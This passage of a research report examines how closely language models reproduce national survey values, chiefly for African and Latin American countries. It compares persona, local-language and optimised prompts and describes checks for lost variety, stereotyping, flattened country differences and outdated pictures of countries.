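| Independence | 49.7% | Not picked | −0.99 |
| Determination | 36.5% | Not picked | −0.76 |
| Religious faith | 41.0% | Not picked | +0.83 |
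| Obedience | 37.9% | Not picked | +0.78 |
| *Average* | | | *−0.40* |
| **Survival–self-expression axis** | | | |
| Homosexuality | 3.58 | 1 | −0.80 |
| Trust | 1.72 | 2 (be very careful) | −0.63 |
| Signing a petition | 2.20 | 3 (would never) | −0.98 |
| Happiness | 1.89 | 2 (rather happy) | −0.15 |
| National goals | 1.78 | 2 (mixed) | +0.35 |
| *Average* | | | *−0.44* |

This perfectly informed model is 0.60 units from the population it represents, about as far as Qwen was with no country in the prompt. It leaves out independence, which just under half of respondents named. Adding that one choice would reduce the distance to 0.47.

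A persona that gives a country's most common answers leaves out the minority's views, so it will tend to make a mostly traditional country look more traditional than it is and a mostly secular country look more secular. This could explain part of what happened to Finland in the 2024 tests. A simulated average Finn who always gives the majority's answer may land well beyond the real Finland, in a corner of the map with no countries. The published distances don't include the direction of the error, so this is a guess.

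Personas should work better where people agree. On religion, country prompting with personas may look more successful in uniformly devout Nigeria than in divided Uruguay, even if the model has equally good information about both.

Comparing the 35% reduction for GPT-4o with the 61% to 71% for the 2026 models therefore doesn't measure progress, because an unknown part of GPT-4o's remaining 1.57 units comes from treating one respondent as a nation. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give the same model both tasks for the same countries.

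Anyone studying public opinion needs the model to estimate percentages, while a company testing how a chatbot sounds when it plays a Kenyan customer needs the persona. Accurate percentages are weak evidence of how that persona will behave.

Researchers who want a model's percentages can get them in several ways. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, describe three:

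- reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer option, which tend to pile up on one or two answers far more than people's opinions do
- asking the model for a string of 30 sample answers, which is a small sample
- asking it to state the percentages directly

They chose the last because an earlier comparison had found it the most accurate. Daryani and colleagues did the same.

Stated percentages may be less stable than they seem. Daryani and colleagues used one wording per condition, citing Liu and colleagues, who reported correlations above 0.96 between results from their usual prompts and altered ones. But those correlations compare how well the model matched each country before and after the change. If an altered prompt made the model's estimates worse by the same amount everywhere, the correlation would still be perfect. The alterations were also mild. Liu and colleagues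 shuffled the answer options, changed the numbers in the sample answers and cut the number of samples from five to three. Neither study tested a different tone, which greatly changed some small models' answers in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests.

How the prompt describes people also matters. "Adults living in Brazil" matches the survey, which interviews residents whatever their nationality. "Born in and living in" leaves out immigrants, and "a Brazilian person" could live abroad. For most African and Latin American countries this should make little difference, but a researcher may as well use the survey's definition.

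### Prompting in the local language

Many users in São Paulo or Cairo will never write to a model in English. The evidence is that prompting in the local language brings a model's answers a little closer to local views in Latin America, but less than naming the country does.

Liu and colleagues used 144 World Values Survey questions to test how naming the country affects the answers of eight models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. They asked the models to give a percentage for each answer, in English and in the local language, with and without an instruction to answer like people from the country. The table shows their scores converted into the average gap between the models' distribution of answers and the public's, in points on a ten-point question.

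| Country | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.31 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Argentina | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| Chile | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Uruguay | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.15 |

All these improvements are small. Naming Brazil in an English prompt narrowed the gap by 0.15 points, and switching that prompt to Portuguese narrowed it by another 0.07. In every country, naming the country in English worked at least as well as changing the language without naming the country.

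Liu and colleagues report that prompting in the local language helped in over 82% of their comparisons across ten countries. The Latin American results are weaker. With no country named, the local language helped seven of the eight models on Brazil, six on Argentina, five on Chile and three on Uruguay, or 21 of 32 comparisons. They suggest that a Spanish prompt may produce an average opinion for the whole Spanish-speaking world. This fits the order of the results, since Uruguay is among the least typical Spanish-speaking countries and Brazilian Portuguese is spoken mostly in Brazil. A proper test would include Peru and Guatemala, where opinion is much more traditional.

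The benefit of adding the local language may also be disappearing. For GPT-5, the newest model and the most accurate overall, adding it to a prompt that already named the country made the match slightly worse in Brazil (from 0.92 to 1.01 points), Argentina (0.81 to 0.84) and Chile (0.76 to 0.78), and made almost no difference in Uruguay. The improvement in the table's averages comes from the older models.

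Giving the model real survey results was more useful. Liu and colleagues tried prompts that named the country and included its people's answers to five other questions. In English, this reduced the gap to 1.07 points for Brazil, 1.03 for Argentina, 0.91 for Chile and 1.14 for Uruguay, slightly smaller in each case than with a translated prompt. Someone who wants to estimate how Nigerians would answer a question never surveyed there could include their answers to questions that have been. If those questions are too close to the one being tested, the model will mostly copy the answers.

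*LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, reports that naming the culture in the prompt brought ten models' answers closer to people's than changing the prompt's language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. The models leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn had models pick single answers and measured success by correlation, which is higher when models get the differences between countries right. Liu and colleagues measured how close the percentages were for one country at a time. If Portuguese moved all of a model's answers a little closer to Brazilian ones, only Liu and colleagues' measure would be sure to detect it. Since the gains were under a tenth of a point for most countries, it isn't surprising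 that only one method detected them.

Translation can also change the question. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed that the English survey asks about "having casual sex", while the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal marital relationship. A model that gives stricter answers in Arabic may only be responding to the stricter wording. Egyptians answered the Arabic version, so using it makes the comparison with them fairer. But a closer match with their answers would not show that writing in Arabic gives the model an Egyptian outlook.

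Naming a culture made models more likely to give a usable answer. They did so for 93% of prompts when answering as an unspecified human in the local language, 95% when the prompt also named the culture, and 97% when it named the culture in English. Abortion was among the topics with the most unusable answers, so naming a culture may be worth trying where a model otherwise refuses.

Neither study tested the effect of language in sub-Saharan Africa. Liu and colleagues included only countries where all interviews were in a single language that the models support, which excludes Nigeria, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Their list gives Swahili as Kenya's only questionnaire language, so Kenya would qualify for any model that handles Swahili well. For Nigeria, a researcher could compare a model's answers to Hausa prompts with the answers of people interviewed in Hausa, and do the same for Igbo and Yoruba.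 Results from Spanish and Portuguese are a weak guide to results in these African languages, because models were trained on far more Spanish and Portuguese text.

### Letting software write the prompt

Researchers wrote all the prompts described so far by hand. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) used software to search for a better one. They worked with five models that anyone can download: two versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma 3 and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

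They began by repeating the 2024 procedure with a short opening, "You are a citizen of", followed by the country's name. This brought all five models closer to the countries on average, so the effect isn't peculiar to OpenAI's commercial models. Then they used DSPy, a toolkit that treats the prompt as something to optimise:

1. A second model suggests several versions of the instruction.
2. The model under test answers the ten map questions with each version, for a set of training countries.
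3. The software calculates the average distance from those countries' surveyed positions, keeps the versions with the smallest distance and tries to improve them.
4. The researchers test the winning instruction on countries that the search didn't use. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth of the countries each time.

The gains depended on the search method and on which model suggested the instructions. The best combination used a search method called MIPROv2, with the larger gpt-oss model suggesting the instructions, and it beat the plain citizen sentence for all five models except Llama 3.3. Llama 4 improved under every combination, while Gemma and the two gpt-oss models beat the plain sentence only under the best one. When a very small model suggested the instructions, there was often no gain.

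Eren and colleagues report that, compared with a prompt that names no country, the optimised prompt brought the larger gpt-oss model 4.29 units closer to Jordan and only 0.14 closer to the United States. These gains include whatever a plain sentence naming the country would have achieved. GPT-4o had already moved 3.74 units closer to Jordan in 2024 with a handwritten prompt. Judging the optimiser requires the difference between the optimised prompt and the plain one for each country, and the paper's text doesn't give that figure for any African or Latin American country.

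The software also selects instructions only by how much they reduce the average distance across all its training countries, so it can keep one that increases the distance for Nigeria if it reduces the distance for enough European countries. Eren and colleagues found that some prompts helped most countries and harmed others.

The models were also answering as single citizens, which distorts their answers. An instruction that merely encouraged moderate answers would bring many personas closer to their national averages without improving the model's knowledge of any country. For example, an optimised persona for Guatemala that answers 4 on homosexuality would be very close to the national average, even though few Guatemalans chose 4. It is unclear whether the winning instruction had this effect, but a researcher can check by reading it and looking at the answers to each question.

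## Checking for lost variety, stereotypes and outdated pictures

Distances on the cultural map compare averages, so they can't show whether a model misses the disagreements within a country, attributes the same opinions to devout and lapsed Kenyans, or describes Brazil as it was ten years ago. Each fault needs a separate check.

### Same average, different public

Suppose 40% of a country's people rate the importance of God at 1 and the other 60% rate it at 10, and we use two hypothetical models to predict these ratings.

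| | Country | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose 1 | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Chose 6 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Chose 7 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Chose 10 | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Average | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Distance from the country, in points | – | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Distance as a share of the scale | – | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Model A's average is exactly right, but its answers are all moderate and leave out both the devout and the indifferent. Model B reproduces the split between these groups well, although its average is almost a point too high.

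The Wasserstein distance, which ChronoCulture uses to score estimates, measures this difference as the least total movement of answers needed to turn one distribution into the other. If the country had 100 people, matching Model A's prediction would mean moving the 40 people at 1 up five steps to 6, which takes 200 steps. Of the 60 people at 10, 20 would move down four steps to 6 and 40 would move down three steps to 7, which takes another 200. The total is 400 steps, or 4 per person. Dividing by 9, the length of the scale, gives 0.44. Matching Model B's prediction takes only ten people moving nine steps each, so its distance from the country is less than a quarter of Model A's.

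For real data, there is no need to work out who moves where. Saha and colleagues use this formula for a question with K evenly spaced answers:

W = Σ |F₁(k) − F₂(k)| / (K − 1)

F₁(k) and F₂(k) are the shares of the two distributions at answer k or lower, and the sum runs from the first answer to the second-to-last. A quicker check is to compare standard deviations, which are 4.4 points for the invented country and 0.5 for Model A.

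Comparing only the most common answers often misses shifts in opinion. When Saha and colleagues looked at questions on which a country's opinion had shifted between two surveys, the most common answer was the same in both years 68% of the time.

Assistant training may be one reason models lose variety. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests. They measured how divided people were on each question with normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. Tuning greatly improved predictions on questions where people agreed. The benefit was smaller on questions where people were more divided, and above an entropy of about 0.8, tuning made predictions worse.

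By this measure, the importance of God is an easy question for Nigeria, where the survey shares give an entropy of at most 0.31, and a hard one for Uruguay, where it could be as high as 0.83. However, Hu and colleagues read the untuned models' probabilities for each option but asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the training may not account for the whole pattern.

### Adding age, education or religion to the persona

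An obvious remedy is to have models answer as many different Chileans instead of one average Chilean. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) created a synthetic counterpart for each of 1,482 people interviewed face to face in Chile in 2024. One prompt gave the person's region, urban or rural area, age, sex, education, socioeconomic group and occupation. A second added political interest and ideology. Thirteen models then played each person and rated Chile's economic situation.

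The political details raised the share of synthetic respondents who gave the same answer as their human counterpart for five models, lowered it for seven and made no difference for one. No model matched more than 55% of people. The F1 score, which penalises a model for ignoring less common answers, rose for ten of the thirteen. The political details may therefore have made the synthetic Chileans more varied without making them reliably more accurate as individuals. Both prompts included age, sex and education, so the study can't show whether including those details works better than naming only Chile.

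The researchers then tested four models on 16 questions and reported excellent results on trust. The best of these results illustrates lost variety. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all had an accuracy of 0.940, a precision of 0.883 and an F1 score of 0.911. If 94% of people had given the same answer, a program that always gave that answer would get the same three scores. Its precision, averaged over the answers people gave, would be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. The scores of the two GPT-4o models on trust in Congress fit the same pattern.

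All 1,482 synthetic Chileans therefore almost certainly gave the same answer about parties, whatever their age, class or politics. That answer is a good guess for any one Chilean, but it leaves out everyone who disagrees. Only one of the 16 questions, on trust in the Catholic Church, was about religion, and it is not among the study's fifteen best results.

Some groups were easier to simulate than others. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was on average 3.4 percentage points higher for Chileans aged 45 to 59 than for those under 30. Scores did not differ clearly between men and women or between urban and rural areas. González-Bustamante and colleagues did not compare levels of education or social class.

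Hu and colleagues tested more kinds of groups in SimBench. Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro supplied 44% of the test's questions about specific groups, and three surveys covering mainly other regions supplied the rest. A prediction scored 100 if it matched people's answers exactly and 0 if it was no better than assuming every answer was equally common. All five models they compared scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower on specific groups than on the general population. The drop depended on the trait that defined the group.

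| Trait in the prompt | Change in score from the general population |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Religious practice shows by far the largest loss, which is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate churchgoing Brazilians or non-practising Ghanaians. But these figures combine all five surveys, so the loss could be larger or smaller in Africa and Latin America. Hu and colleagues also deliberately chose questions on which groups differ most, and they regard the losses as an upper limit.

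The table compares two tasks, predicting everyone's answers and predicting one group's. The second may be harder, so the table doesn't show that adding a trait made the predictions worse. To find out whether mentioning religion helps, a researcher would have to predict devout Ghanaians' answers twice, with and without the word "devout", and compare both predictions with what devout Ghanaians said. SimBench describes groups by one trait at a time, so it can't test that combination of country and religion.

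For the general population, Afrobarometer was among the datasets on which the best models scored well. Yet in Hu and colleagues' regression across many models, errors were about 3.7 percentage points smaller on Latinobarómetro, after allowing for how divided people were. Both findings can be true because the score measures improvement over an even spread of answers, which is easier to beat where opinion is lopsided.

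Such details can probably help only to a limited extent. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites earlier research in which traits such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks, so even a model that used these traits perfectly would miss most of the differences between individuals.

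Their own study tried extra training instead, using 63 personas from the United States, Poland and China. They trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the five personas it represented worst. This reduced its measured bias by 16.8%, but its worst errors moved from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. A developer who trains a model on devout Nigerians should therefore check whether it has become worse at describing other Nigerians or people in other countries.

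### Do personas exaggerate religion and tradition?

A model can also portray Africans and Latin Americans as more religious or conservative than they are. National averages are bad at detecting this in Nigeria, where the average rating for the importance of God is already close to the maximum of 10. The exaggeration would be easier to notice by checking whether the model's answers leave out the 14% of Nigerians who chose a number below 10, or by using a question that divides people more evenly, such as one about divorce in Kenya.

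There is some evidence that models exaggerate traditional values. Three of the four 2026 models leaned slightly toward tradition, and the texts in the 2023 study by Benkler and colleagues were overly traditional. Daryani and colleagues also found that Gemini, when the prompt named both the country and the year, spread countries about 11% too far apart on the traditional–secular axis (95% confidence interval 1% to 23%). Spreading countries too far apart tends to make the most traditional ones appear too traditional.

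The evidence that models understate traditional values is about as strong. Qwen leans secular, the 2026 models overestimate how far people accept abortion and homosexuality, and the 2024 models neglect obedience in Brazil.

Invented characters provide only indirect evidence. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, gpt-oss-20B wrote a character for every combination of ten values, from religiosity to national pride, and chose a plausible country for each. Most of the characters came from North America and Europe. Many of the combinations called for a highly religious character, so the model doesn't seem to have placed religious people only in Africa or Latin America. But the study didn't compare the characters from those regions with real people there.

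Some exaggeration could also come from personas giving only the majority's answers rather than from prejudice. Most of the evidence concerns national positions and survey answers, so it doesn't settle how a model writes at length as a Kenyan nurse or a Guatemalan grandfather. Stereotypes may be much stronger in that kind of writing. A researcher could ask a model for 200 short portraits of Kenyans without mentioning religion or marriage in the prompt, have Kenyan readers record each character's faith and views on divorce, and compare the results with survey percentages. Adding portraits of Swedes would show whether the model exaggerates religion everywhere or only in some countries.

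### Flattened differences between countries

Claude Opus 4.8 has the opposite problem from Gemini. Daryani and colleagues compared the spread of the 40 countries in each model's answers with their spread in the survey. A ratio of 1 means the two spreads are equal.

| Model | Traditional–secular axis | Survival–self-expression axis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
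| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Claude reproduced only 65% of the real spread on the axis that includes God, abortion and obedience. The prompts named the country but not the year, and adding the year left the figure unchanged. Qwen flattened the spread on the other axis. Among the remaining ratios of model spread to real spread, only Claude's 0.89 is statistically different from 1, and it barely reaches significance.

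Flattening can make a model's average lean misleading. Suppose Claude moved every country 35% of the way toward the average country and then shifted them all 0.049 units toward tradition, which is its average error. A country half a unit more traditional than average would move 0.175 units toward the secular end and 0.049 units back. It would end up 0.126 units too secular, even though Claude leans slightly too traditional overall. A country half a unit more secular than average would end up 0.224 units too traditional.

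An error of 0.126, spread over all eight parts of the axis, is equivalent to rating the importance of God about 0.4 points too low. That is small for one country, but it matters when comparing Nigeria with Uruguay, because flattening moves both countries' scores toward each other. Correlations stay the same if every distance shrinks by a third, so they won't reveal the problem.

### Outdated pictures

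If a prompt names a country but no year, a model should describe the present. To test this, Daryani and colleagues took the 36 countries whose positions had moved noticeably since about 2000 and checked which of each country's past surveys was closest to the model's answer. The last row of the table shows the results expected by chance, given that 22 of these countries had three surveys and 14 had four.

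| Model | Average lag in years | Average lag in surveys | Latest survey is closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 0.69 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 0.97 | 36% |
| Chance | – | 1.19 | 30% |

Claude's lag of 0.97 surveys, or about seven years, doesn't establish that its picture of countries is out of date. The lag can't be negative, so any error that puts a model closer to an older survey counts as being out of date, even if it has nothing to do with time. The lag's 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.25 includes the 1.19 expected by chance, and Claude was on average almost as close to the previous survey (0.184 units away) as to the latest (0.180). Its picture may be too imprecise to match to a particular period, rather than old. Gemini's and Qwen's answers are closer to recent surveys.

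Saha and colleagues found something similar for individual questions. Where at least three surveys were available, Llama 3.3's undated answers were closest to the newest survey 36% of the time, against 31% expected by chance.

#### Zimbabwe, Brazil and Colombia

Zimbabwe's values moved in one direction between the 2001 and 2012 surveys and had turned back by 2020. Together these movements total 0.49 units, more than the average country's distance from the centre of the map. If the two movements were equally long, Zimbabwe would have finished only about 0.14 units from where it started, so comparing 2001 with 2020 would miss most of the change.

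Daryani and colleagues asked the models about Zimbabwe in each survey year: 2001, 2012 and 2020. Qwen's answers moved 25% as far as the survey results did, Claude's and Gemini's 19%, and GPT-5.5's 15%. Only Claude's answers turned back sharply in 2012, at almost the same angle as the survey results, but they moved just 0.09 units in total. Any of these models would give a user nearly the same picture of Zimbabwean values for 2012 as for 2001 or 2020.

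Most of Zimbabwe's reversal was on the survival–self-expression axis, so it mainly concerns subjects such as trust, happiness and signing petitions, not God or obedience. The researchers also found the reversal in a second set of value scores, but both sets come from the World Values Survey. If the 2012 fieldwork differed in some way from the other two rounds, both could show a reversal that never happened.

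Brazil is a simpler case because it moved steadily in one direction, by about 0.17 units between 2006 and 2018. It is one of ten countries with a clear direction of change. In the median country of that group, Claude reproduced 45% of the real movement, Gemini 56%, GPT-5.5 58% and Qwen 68%. If Brazil is typical, the models would show it moving by only 0.08 to 0.12 units. So GPT-5.5 could still make the Brazil of 2006 look too modern, even though it placed today's Brazil almost perfectly.

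Models can also overstate change. In four countries whose positions hardly moved, including Colombia, the median movement was 0.097 units, but the models showed 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but a researcher studying Colombian trends should be wary of any change that appears only in a model's answers.

#### Changes in religion

On the cultural map, other changes can hide a change in religious belief. Saha and colleagues avoided this in ChronoCulture by testing questions one at a time, using 10,360 pairs of older and newer results from surveys between 1985 and 2022.

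The study's clearest African example on religion is confidence in religious institutions in Morocco. Moroccans' answers changed substantially between the two surveys, but Llama 3.3 predicted exactly the same percentages for both years. On the importance of religion, Llama understated the change in the United States, predicted none in Australia, exaggerated it in South Korea and got the direction wrong in India. These are selected examples from one older model, so they don't show how often each mistake happens.

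Naming a year usually helped little, but religion was a partial exception. When opinion had changed a lot, naming the older year improved the six models' predictions on religious and moral questions by an average of 0.026 on the Wasserstein scale, or about 0.23 points on a ten-point question. Only family had a larger reported gain. When opinion had changed little or moderately, using the undated answer for both years worked better than asking about each year separately.

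On World Values Survey questions of all kinds, the models were as accurate for sub-Saharan Africa as for the West when opinion was stable. Large changes produced a gap:

| Region | Both years accurate | Right direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 35% | 75–77% |
| Latin America | 29% | 75–77% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 19% | 43% |

The models' score for predicting the direction of change in African opinion looks worse than chance, but some of the failures are probably cases where the model predicted no change. Real changes were broadly similar in size across regions, so bigger changes in Africa are unlikely to explain the gap. The models seem to capture current African opinion better than how it has changed.

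### Signs of each fault

| Fault | Sign in the model's answers | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost variety within a country | The average is right, but the standard deviation is much smaller than the public's | Calculate the Wasserstein distance for each question |
| Ignored personal details | Old and young, or devout and non-religious, personas give the same answers | Compare the gaps between groups with the gaps in the survey |
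| Stereotyped groups | Those gaps are larger than in the survey | Use cases that break the pattern, such as non-religious Brazilians who oppose abortion |
| Exaggerated tradition | Minorities disappear, and personas agree on questions that divide the real public | Test divorce in Kenya or the importance of God in Uruguay |
| Flattened countries | Traditional countries come out too secular and secular ones too traditional | Divide the spread of the model's country positions by the survey's |
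| Outdated picture | The model is closer to an older survey, mainly on questions where opinion has changed | Compare its lag with the lag expected by chance |
| Missing history | Answers for two years are nearly identical although the public's changed | Ask about both years and compare the size and direction of the change |
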